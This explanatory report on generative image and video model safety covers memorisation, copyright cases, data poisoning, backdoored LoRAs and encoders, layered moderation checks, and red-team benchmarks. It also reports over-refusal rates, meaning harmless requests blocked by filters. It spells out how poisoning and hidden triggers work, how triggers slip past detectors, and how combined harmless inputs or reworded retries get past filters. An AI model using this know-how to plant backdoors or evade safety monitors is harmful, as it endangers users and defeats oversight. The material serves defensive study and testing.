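Deduplication is the best first step. Before OpenAI deduplicated the data for DALL·E 2, the model sometimes reproduced training pictures. Afterwards, OpenAI prompted the model with 50,000 captions from the training set and found no copies. But this test used one caption at a time and one type of search, so a more persistent attacker might still find some. People also slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

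Varying the captions also helps reduce copying, because no caption is then tied to a single picture. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that repeated captions contributed to copying and recommended varying them.

A provider can also look for signs of memorisation during generation. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), Wen, Liu and colleagues found that memorised prompts cause an unusually large difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, even at the first step. Guidance already computes both predictions, so the check adds little computation. Distilled models that don't compute both would need another method.

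Removing the responsible weights after training is less reliable. *Finding Dori* (2025), by Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, reports that small changes to the prompt's vectors could bring back pictures that earlier researchers had supposedly pruned from a model. Differential privacy is a training method that mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one example can affect the weights. Carlini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, but training failed.

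### Copied pictures and protected characters

Copyright disputes often involve two acts, reproducing a particular training picture and drawing a protected character on request. Deduplication makes the first less likely but has little effect on the second, because a model can learn Darth Vader from thousands of different film stills, toy photos and fan drawings without memorising any of them. To prevent a model from drawing the character, the builder has to remove it from the data or block it in the service. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) lists the replication of trademarked and other protected material as a risk that remains after data filtering.

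A third question is whether copying the pictures for training was lawful. The main American rulings so far concern text, and *AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026) lists three as of July. Courts accepted training as fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, but rejected the defence in a case over a legal research tool. Meta won largely because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence, and the judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse a library of pirated books. An image company therefore can't count on a fair use defence succeeding.

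The image cases are moving slowly. Artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in January 2023. The next major hearing is set for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), and there is no trial date. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 139 American copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August 2026.

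Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use and has demanded records of the studios' own use of AI, according to Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*. On 29 September 2026 a judge approved terms requiring Midjourney to hand over all the data it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the data must include captions and metadata and come with a sworn statement that nothing is missing. A builder with poor records would struggle to comply with such an order.

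Midjourney also wants the court to dismiss the claim that it is liable for its users' infringement, citing a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited internet providers' liability. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in October.

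EVOX is suing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over about 104,000 of its car photographs. The companies argue that the generated images copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). If the court accepts this, EVOX would need to show closer copies to win its claim over the generated images, but it could still challenge the training.

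### Getty's case against Stability AI

In the British case, Getty Images dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. It then argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that in November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible could be such a copy. But the court dismissed the claim because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

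A week later, in a case against OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by a model did count as copies. The two courts considered different evidence and applied different laws. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty had not argued that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. A claimant who could extract particular photographs from the model would have a stronger argument.

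Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with Getty's watermark because the training data contained so many watermarked previews. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, the court held Stability AI responsible instead of the user who typed the prompt, since the company controlled the training data. Filtering out watermarked pictures would have greatly reduced this risk.

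The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal on the copyright claim in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The same month, an adviser to the European Union's top court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright. That case, described in Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, is about news articles, but the reasoning could matter for pictures too.

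### The dispute over Seedance 2.0

Soon after ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyrights. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, followed on 20 February with its first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

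A lawsuit against ByteDance would have been difficult. The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* quotes the copyright lawyer Andres Guadamuz, who argued that the company could ignore an American case and that a judgment would be worthless unless a country where ByteDance holds assets enforced it.

The association and ByteDance signed a memorandum instead and announced it on 17 August. The memorandum covers Seedance and the image model Seedream in services such as TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). ByteDance had reportedly added the protections to Seedance 2.5 a month earlier, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). The agreement concerns safeguards and doesn't settle whether ByteDance's training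 was lawful. Outsiders can test whether the service still generates a character, but without an account of the training data they can't test whether the films remain in it.

### Planted pictures

Data poisoning exploits the same averaging that makes training work. If 1% of the pictures captioned "dog" show cats, a perfectly trained model will draw a cat for about 1% of prompts for a dog. A crude attack therefore needs a large share of the pictures captioned with its subject, and checking that captions match their pictures would find many of the fakes.

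In 2023, Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced Nightshade, which made each planted picture far more effective. It slightly alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that people still see a dog but a model extracts features of something else. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL drew one subject, and its pictures of related subjects got worse too. So few are enough because even a huge data set has few examples of most subjects. The team offered the tool to artists as a deterrent against unlicensed training.

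Getting pictures into a data set can be cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that someone could have controlled 0.01% of the open data set LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired web domains for $60. That is hundreds of times as many pictures as Nightshade needed for one subject.

Larger data sets may not offer much protection either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents could install a hidden trigger in language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and the finding may not hold for image models.

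Some attacks need no trigger. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), Jang, Choi and colleagues blended logos naturally into the pictures in a fine-tuning set. The resulting model added the logos to its own pictures even though the prompts did not mention them. A user might take such a logo for a coincidence, and a tester checking for forbidden content would have no reason to flag it.

### Tampered add-ons

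An attacker who distributes LoRAs doesn't need access to the original data. A LoRA changes a weight matrix *W* to *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. In FLUX.2 klein 4B, which has a width of 3,072, a square matrix has about 9.4 million values. A typical LoRA of rank 16 uses 98,304 values for that matrix, about 1% as many. This small change can teach the model both the advertised style and a hidden behaviour.

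*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes such an add-on, which behaves normally until the prompt contains a chosen word and then produces the attacker's picture. A reviewer could try a thousand ordinary prompts and find nothing wrong. The attack worked in 99.8% of tests. Text encoders are vulnerable too. In *Rickrolling the Artist* (2023), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting altered Stable Diffusion's encoder so that a single unusual character in the prompt changed the result.

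### Defences and their limits

Checking sources is the easiest defence. A data set that lists links can also store a fingerprint of each original file, so that software can reject any file that has changed since. But websites often resize or recompress pictures for harmless reasons, and strict checking would reject those too. A reputable domain doesn't guarantee a safe picture either. Microsoft says its crawl leans towards a handful of large social platforms and image hosts, where anyone can post. Strangers have fewer ways to add harmful pictures to licensed collections.

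Filtering works well against known methods. *LightShed* (2025), by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, reports detecting pictures altered with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removing much of the alteration. But the detector was trained on examples of Nightshade's output, so it might miss alterations made by a new method. The result also disappointed artists who had relied on these alterations for protection.

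Detectors of hidden triggers have a weaker record. In *T2IShield* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for prompts in which one word dominates the model's attention across the whole picture, a pattern that early triggers produced. They reported an F1 score of 88.9%, a measure that reflects both missed triggers and false alarms. *Trigger without Trace* (2025), by members of the same group, introduced a trigger that avoids this pattern. It worked 97.5% of the time, and over 98% of the prompts that contained it escaped three leading detectors.

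An operator who needs an outside LoRA can still reduce the risk. The operator can choose a file in the safetensors format, which stores only numbers, because some older formats can run hidden code when software opens them. The operator can also generate pictures with and without the LoRA from the same prompts and starting noise, then look for changes unrelated to its advertised purpose. This test can reveal a logo that appears in every picture, but it misses changes that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger the tester never types. Training the LoRA in-house on pictures of known origin is safer for a service with many users.

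## Placing checks around a hosted generator

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can check a request before generation starts, check the picture before anyone sees it, and review the user's account later. OpenAI describes this arrangement for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026. Suppose a user uploads two portraits and asks for a picture of the two people embracing.

### Following one request

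A language model checks the request first and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's policies. Stopping a request here saves the most computation, because the image model hasn't started. But the check has to predict a picture from a description. It may refuse a make-up artist who asks for a realistic wound, and it will pass a harmless-sounding request, such as one for a hug, when the harm lies in the uploaded pictures or in details the generator adds later.

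The request then goes to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model. This monitor receives all the text and pictures sent to the generator, so it should also cover any details that a prompt rewriter has added. OpenAI now analyses the prompt and input pictures together to find malicious edits, a step missing from its April description of Images 2.0. Here the monitor might detect that one of the two people looks like a child, but it can't determine whether they know each other or agreed to the picture. If it refused every request where this was uncertain, it would also refuse the woman who wants a picture with her late grandfather.

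The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so a blocked picture takes as much computation as a delivered one. Honest users also wait for this check. A provider can run the earlier checks while generation begins, but this one can't start until the picture exists. OpenAI does not publish the delay. A one-second check would make the wait 2.7 times as long for Mage-Flow's four-step model, which generates a picture in 0.59 seconds, but would add only 23% for the 20-step model, which takes 4.37 seconds. Checks therefore take up a larger share of the wait as generators get faster, and OpenAI cut its own generation time by up to half with this release.

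Review continues after the user has the picture. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse, and it suspends some accounts. This kind of review can find patterns that no check on a single request could, such as forty pictures of the same colleague in a stranger's arms. It also adds no delay for the user and gives reviewers time to consider unclear cases. However, it can't retrieve the picture, and a suspended user may open another account. OpenAI also marks each picture with C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark, which may help people trace it.

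### How much a second check adds

In April, OpenAI measured two of these checks separately on Images 2.0. Hostile prompts produced 685 forbidden pictures in the ordinary mode. The check on the picture caught 87.3% of them, and the check on the prompt caught 77.2%.

Two checks help most when they fail on different cases. If the prompt check and the picture check had failed independently, both would have missed the same 20 or so of the 685 pictures. They both missed 27. In thinking mode, where the model plans the picture first, the picture check caught 76.9% of violations and the prompt check caught only 47.8%. Both missed 58 of the 464 violations, close to the 56 expected if they failed independently. So the checks shared few weaknesses, at least on these prompts.

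One weakness of the test is that another AI model graded the pictures, using a consensus of ten judgements to decide which broke the rules. If the grader and the monitor both miss a violation, the results count that picture as safe.

### The September results

For Images 2.5, OpenAI again used prompts designed to obtain forbidden pictures and sorted the results into three groups: safe pictures, requests stopped by a check, and unsafe pictures that reached the user. Unsafe pictures reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, the slower and more precise of the two new models, and for 1.41% with Flare, the faster one. The rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%.

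The last column of the table gives the share of cases without a safe picture that the checks stopped.

| Category | Safe picture | No picture | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% | 95% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% | 100% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% | 99% |
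| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% | 96% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 94% |
| Other, including fabricated depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% | 78% |

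*Sunburst except where stated.*

The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% may be due to chance. OpenAI compared the two models on the same prompts using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where their results differ. It found no statistically significant difference in unsafe pictures shown, overall or in any category, but the rise in safe pictures, from 75.2% to 77.0%, was significant. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but the percentages are consistent with 3,112, the number in its April test. That would mean 34 unsafe pictures from Sunburst and 51 from Images 2.0.

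Some categories are much smaller. The extremism figures are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a system with no failures in 39 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 7%.

The 95% in the first row includes requests that OpenAI refused before generation. Some of those might have produced harmless pictures, so the figure is not a detection rate for unsafe ones. The differences between categories are still informative. Nudity is visible in the pixels, so a check can reject it without knowing what the user plans to do. Wrongdoing more often depends on purpose, which probably explains why the checks stopped only 78% of those cases.

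OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 also differ between its two reports. In April, 0.9% of pictures in the ordinary mode broke the rules and got past both checks, while the September baseline is 1.64%. The two tests measured different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that the product got worse.

### Trying again

A user can repeat a request that fails. If each attempt has a chance *p* of producing an unsafe picture, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

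1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0109 and *n* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.9891¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%. At the 1.64% rate of Images 2.0, the result would be 81%. The newer system would therefore be more likely to delay a persistent attacker than to stop one.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent. The 1.09% is an average over many different prompts. If about one prompt in 92 always succeeded and the others never did, the average would be the same. But someone who picked one prompt at random and sent it 100 times would have a 1.09% chance of success, not the 67% that independent attempts would give. An attacker who changes the wording after every refusal could do better than 67%, because each refusal gives some information about the check. But a hundred hostile requests from one account also give the later review many chances to catch the attacker.

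Attackers can also use prompts that aren't on OpenAI's list. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reports that security researchers found a fairly consistent way past the filters of recent OpenAI and Google models. Outsiders who find such a gap may struggle to report it. According to a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline, researchers who alerted OpenAI to a different problem in May received only an automated response.

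The test does not measure how many unsafe pictures ordinary users receive. Every prompt in it was hostile, so the 1.09% rate can't be applied to all of the more than 3 billion pictures that OpenAI's services produce each week. If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, about 3,300 unsafe pictures would get through each week, and if one in 100 were, about 327,000 would. OpenAI does not publish the share of requests that are this hostile.

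### Harmless requests that get blocked

A check can catch more forbidden pictures by blocking more of everything, so its catch rate means little without its false refusal rate. OpenAI gives no false refusal rate for Images 2.5. At 3 billion pictures a week, each percentage point of false refusals would be 30 million pictures a week.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports a test of the output checks on Sora 2, a video generator the company has since closed. OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model trained only to be helpful, then tested whether the checks blocked the unsafe clips and allowed the harmless ones.

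| Category | Unsafe clips missed | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The self-harm check caught the most and also blocked the most harmless clips, 5.4% of them. When violations are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocked clips are harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 clips broke the rule on violence, the violence check would block 95 of those and 2,997 harmless clips at the rates in the table, so 97% of the clips it blocked would be harmless. Everyday clips are probably easier to clear than the harmless ones in OpenAI's test, so the real proportion may be lower.

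Evidence about current image products is mostly anecdotal. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked for six pictures and got only an error message from the safety system. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's forum, a seller of lingerie and sleepwear complains that Google's filter blocks ordinary product pictures. Neither post shows how common the problem is. The best measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested requests with several references and found that Google's filters blocked 55 of 300 mostly ordinary video requests.

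Providers can also let customers choose how strict the checks are. OpenAI's developer service has a default moderation level and a less restrictive one called "low", which helps customers such as medical publishers and horror filmmakers. The system card's results apply only to the configurations OpenAI tested, so a company that chooses "low" should run its own tests.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detector, free to vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the detector flags 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image is therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse, so fewer innocent people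 come under suspicion and reviewers look at fewer irrelevant pictures. Early users had varied results. The hosting company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban.

OpenAI is also adding a step between refusal and a ban. When someone tries to find such material, ChatGPT will show a warning with sources of help, remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

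### Dangerous knowledge in a picture

Image models can now produce long, accurate text and diagrams, so a picture could contain instructions that a chat model would refuse to write. In April, OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances. An expert on biological weapons judged a few of them accurate enough to be potentially helpful, so OpenAI set its safeguards as if the model had high capability in biology.

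The September test was more systematic. OpenAI gave the new models questions from its tests of language models, and they had to answer inside a picture. Neither model reached the threshold for high capability in biology or computer attacks. In April OpenAI had not tested the risk of computer attacks, arguing that an image model cannot run code.

The September result doesn't refute the expert's finding, because questions with gradable answers measure knowledge, while the expert judged whether a particular diagram would help someone. A model could also lose points on a question it can answer because it draws letters poorly.

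For Images 2.5, the monitor still checks every input and output against a biological safety policy written for images, and generation stops if any picture violates it. OpenAI tested the monitor in April on 772 pictures of this kind. It reports that the monitor was comparable in accuracy to its text safeguards but doesn't give the numbers. Human reviewers and reasoning models with strong knowledge of biology also search past conversations for misuse.

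### What Google and Microsoft publish

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists tests by specialist attackers, evaluations by staff outside the development team, and safety filters in the product. It reports a score for overall human preference (1,073, plus or minus 5) but no attack success rate or false refusal rate. The company's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) uses almost the same wording about safety and also omits both rates. Its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a video generator, adds automated attacks to the list of tests and mentions "advanced production filters" without explaining what they check.

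Google also handles dangerous knowledge differently. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, found that it reached none of the company's critical levels, and inferred that the image models were unlikely to reach them either. That inference is plausible about the knowledge in the models, but it doesn't show whether the product's filters would catch a dangerous diagram.

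Microsoft says it tested MAI-Image-2.6 in a range of hostile scenarios and describes the result as "broadly consistent with the prior model version", again without giving a rate.

Because of the missing numbers, a buyer can't compare the three companies from their documents, but the gaps don't mean that these products are less safe than OpenAI's. A buyer who needs to choose would have to send each service the same hostile prompts and a set of harmless requests from the buyer's own business.

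### Checking video

For Sora 2, OpenAI checked the prompt, frames from the finished clip, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. OpenAI does not say how many frames it checked. If a checker samples one frame a second, there is only a 50% chance that any frame will show something that lasts half a second. To be sure of including it, the checker needs two frames a second, or 60 for a 30-second clip.

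Checking every frame separately would still miss some harm. For example, one frame might show a man holding his hand over a glass, and a later frame a woman drinking from it. Each frame looks innocent alone, but in sequence they show him drugging her. *ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 695 unsafe video prompts, 162 of which (23%) belong to categories about sequences, changes over time or context. A written description of the whole clip can preserve the order of events if the model writing it includes the important action.

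Sound is hard to check too. A transcript contains the words but not the voice, so a fake recording of a real person reading a harmless sentence would look harmless in a transcript check. OpenAI concedes in *Creating with Sora safely* that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio. It set stricter rules for Sora than for still pictures because of the added realism, motion and sound, and it scanned the app's public feed again after generation. At launch, it also avoided part of the problem by not accepting video uploads.

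Streaming removes one of these safeguards, because the provider can't check the finished clip before showing it. The provider has to check each chunk together with what came before.

### A defence that reads text and picture together

ConceptGuard, a research system by Ma and colleagues, tries to make a harmful video request safe instead of refusing it. It works on requests that combine a prompt with a starting picture. CLIP first converts both into vectors. A small network then combines them, letting each vector influence the other and learning how much weight to give each. The system compares the combined vector with those of 200 unsafe concepts, 50 in each of four categories: sex, violence, hate and illegal activity.

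If the best match exceeds a threshold, the system changes both inputs. For the text, it takes the 15 best-matching concepts and makes their vectors the columns of a matrix *E*. The matrix

*P* = *E*(*E*ᵀ*E*)⁻¹*E*ᵀ

picks out the part of any vector that lies in the directions of those concepts. For each word vector *t* that lies unusually close to them, the system substitutes *t* − *Pt*, which removes that part and leaves the rest. It does this only during the first 13 generation steps. For the picture, an image editor removes the single best-matching concept.

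In the team's tests, ConceptGuard's detection accuracy was 0.976 overall and 0.944 for the hardest combination, an unsafe picture with a safe prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general vision-language model, scored 0.911 and 0.837. On a second benchmark of 2,085 requests, ConceptGuard scored 0.960 without further training.

The team also generated videos from 100 unsafe requests with CogVideoX, an open model:

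| Defence | Harmful videos |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| SAFREE, which changes only the text | 80% |
| Editing only the picture | 62% |
| Changing both, with concepts from one fixed category | 60–68% |
| Full ConceptGuard | 10% |

Editing only the picture failed because it removed the harmful content from just the first frame. The unchanged prompt directed the movement that followed and brought the content back. The fourth row shows that changing both inputs works only if the system identifies the right concepts.

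The test used only 100 requests, so the true rate for the full system could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also judged which videos were harmful, so the results include its errors. Ma and colleagues report accuracy without separating missed requests from false alarms, so an operator can't tell how many harmless videos the system would alter.

Every unsafe request in these tests had a prompt or a picture that was unsafe by itself, although some of the prompts avoided explicit words. The results therefore provide little evidence about requests whose parts are harmless separately but can be unsafe together, such as two ordinary portraits with a prompt asking for the people in them to embrace. The benchmarks UniSAFE and SafeGen-Bench address such cases.

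## Testing requests whose parts are harmless alone

A tester checks for combined-input failures by requesting the same forbidden result in different ways. A service might refuse a written description of a scene but produce the same scene from two ordinary photographs and a short instruction. A list of hostile prompts would not reveal that gap. When an output is harmless, the tester also has to find out why, because the service may have refused the request or the model may have failed to draw the forbidden scene.

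### One forbidden result, several routes

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, built a large test of this kind. They started from short phrases for forbidden elements, such as "knife attack", and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a scene around each one. It then turned every scene into four requests for a picture:

- **Text to image:** the prompt describes the scene outright.
- **Editing:** the request combines a harmless picture with a harmless instruction.
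- **Combining pictures:** the request has two harmless pictures and a harmless instruction.
- **Several turns:** four harmless steps gradually build the scene.

The test also covers text outputs, using a separate set of targets and three more kinds of request. It has four cases for each of the 781 picture targets and three for each of the 1,226 text targets, or 6,802 in total. Two people reviewed each case, and a third settled disagreements.

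The team tested 15 models, two commercial and 13 open, though not every model could do every task. Three AI models judged whether each output was harmful, and the attack success rate is the average of their verdicts. The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Model | Text to image | Editing | Combining pictures | Several turns | Text outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 29% | 35% | 31% | 6–13% |
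| Gemini 2.5 | 44% | 52% | 44% | 54% | 27–36% |
| Qwen-Image | 73% | 57% | – | 54% | – |
| UniWorld-V1 | 60% | 46% | 29% | 36% | 43–50% |
| OmniGen2 | 56% | 45% | 26% | 17% | 33–44% |
| Nexus-Gen | 43% | 40% | 28% | 19% | 42–43% |

OpenAI and Google have both since replaced their image models, and OpenAI now checks the prompt and the input pictures together. The commercial rates are therefore for older products.

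### Is combining pictures the weak point?

Lee and colleagues conclude that combining pictures and working over several turns both produce more violations than conventional requests. GPT-5's results support this, with its violation rate rising from 26.4% for text to image to 34.8% for combining pictures. With 781 cases per route, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. All three judges found an increase, but its size ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points.

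Gemini's results support only half of the conclusion. Its rate was highest over several turns, but combining pictures gave its lowest rate for image outputs, at 43.5% against 44.0% for text to image. That difference is too small to mean anything, and one judge put combining pictures 7 points below text to image while another put it 5 points above.

The three open models that could combine pictures all produced harmful images less often when doing so than when drawing from text. The open models' average rate for combined pictures was 27.6%, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial models. None of the open models showed signs of a working safety filter, so better safeguards can't explain their lower rate. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models often misunderstood the instruction and drew something arbitrary.

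The comparison between pictures and text is also weaker than it looks, because the two halves of the test use different targets. The text tasks include categories such as cybersecurity and economic harm, which the picture tasks lack. For Gemini, the two halves also used different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text.

People who rated some of the outputs found a smaller difference between Gemini's pictures and its text than the AI judges did. On a scale where 0 is a refusal, 1 is a harmless output and 3 is high risk, the human raters' averages were 1.65 for pictures and 1.56 for text, while the AI judges' were 1.58 and 1.27. The AI judges may therefore have missed some harmful text. Both the human raters and the AI judges scored GPT-5's text as clearly safer than its pictures.

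Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.962 between the AI judges and the human raters, but it is based on 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, and does not measure agreement on individual outputs. Judges' scores can also correlate closely when their standards are very different. When OmniGen2 combined pictures, two judges rated 16% and 17% of the results harmful, while the third rated 45% harmful. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

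Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also drew the test pictures, and the team discarded any case that Gemini refused to draw. This removed some of the requests it was most likely to block, which may have made its rates look worse.

### Refusal and inability

In one *UniSAFE* task, the whole request appears as writing in a picture. The open model Show-o produced no harmful outputs on this task, probably because it couldn't read the request. It wasn't refusing, since its average risk rating was 1.00, the score for harmless outputs. Its successor, Show-o2, produced harmful text in 13% of these cases.

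Lee and colleagues introduced a self-awareness score to separate safe behaviour from failure to follow instructions. The model examines its own output and decides whether it is unsafe, and the score is the share of cases in which it agrees with the outside judge:

score = (number of matching verdicts) / (number of outputs)

Most leading models scored around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest risk rating but a low self-awareness score, so it was better at avoiding harmful outputs than at recognising them.

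The score is useful because a model that recognises its own harmful pictures could help to block them. But a model can still score well because it is unable to draw what was requested. If it misunderstands a request, draws a harmless muddle and calls it safe, the judge agrees and the score rises. The judges found about 26% of OmniGen2's combined pictures harmful, so a model with the same outputs could score about 74% on that task by calling every picture safe.

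A better method is to measure refusal, ability and harm separately. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 11 generators, including several current in 2026. Its 669 prompts are requests for pictures that could help someone cause harm, such as diagrams of dangerous procedures or fabricated records. Three AI judges gave each picture two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well it matched the prompt and one for how fully it achieved the harmful aim.

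| Model | Refused | Match with the prompt | Harmful aim achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 4.64 | 4.93 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.1% | 4.57 | 4.76 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 4.33 | 4.59 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.4% | 3.73 | 3.68 |

Wan 2.7 Image refused least often, yet it achieved the harmful aim least fully. This must be largely because it generates images less well, and a version that generated better images with the same safeguards would probably be more dangerous. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between matching the prompt and achieving the harmful aim was 0.96.

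Some correlation was inevitable because pictures that closely followed prompts asking for harmful things would usually be harmful. Zhu and colleagues checked the automatic scores against human ratings of 300 individual pictures and found rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between averages. However, they tested only text prompts that stated a harmful purpose, so their results show how to separate refusal from inability but do not measure combined-input failures.

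### A starting picture and a prompt for video

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested video generators with 392 pairs of a starting picture and a prompt. One example combines pictures of two presidential candidates with a prompt for a video of them embracing, which could mislead voters.

The results came out in June 2026, but four of the five models date from 2024 and the fifth, I2VGen-XL, from 2023. GPT-4o scored how unsafe each clip was by examining frames from it, and another AI system scored how well the clip followed the prompt.

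| Model | Unsafety (lower is better) | Quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |

The safest model had the lowest quality, and the least safe model had the highest. In the category for celebrities and politics, Gen-3 Turbo scored only 10.3 for unsafety and 25.1 for quality. SafeGen-Bench reports that it struggled even with a harmless request for a woman to start dancing. Its low unsafety score may therefore be due in large part to its failure to follow instructions.

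Quality doesn't fully explain the differences in safety, because Kling was safer than I2VGen-XL and also produced higher-quality videos. The two commercial services, Gen-3 Turbo and Kling, also blocked some requests, but their average scores don't distinguish blocked requests from clips that went wrong. With only five models, the test can't show how much of the difference comes from safeguards.

The team also tested two existing filters, one that checked only the prompt and one that checked only the starting picture. In seven of the ten categories, these filters failed about 80% of the time. The prompt filter caught 35% of the self-harm prompts but none of the misinformation prompts. Some of the self-harm prompts described the act outright, so they were not harmless alone. Reporting such cases separately would make the test cleaner.

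Text filters perform far better when the prompt contains the harm. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 risky text prompts in 14 categories and tested eight open image models. They generated two pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if either picture was risky. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, 79% of prompts succeeded without a filter. A list of forbidden words reduced the rate to 12%, and a text classifier reduced it to about 25%, averaged over the categories. Two image classifiers reduced it to 66% and 51%, and all four filters together reduced it to 9%.

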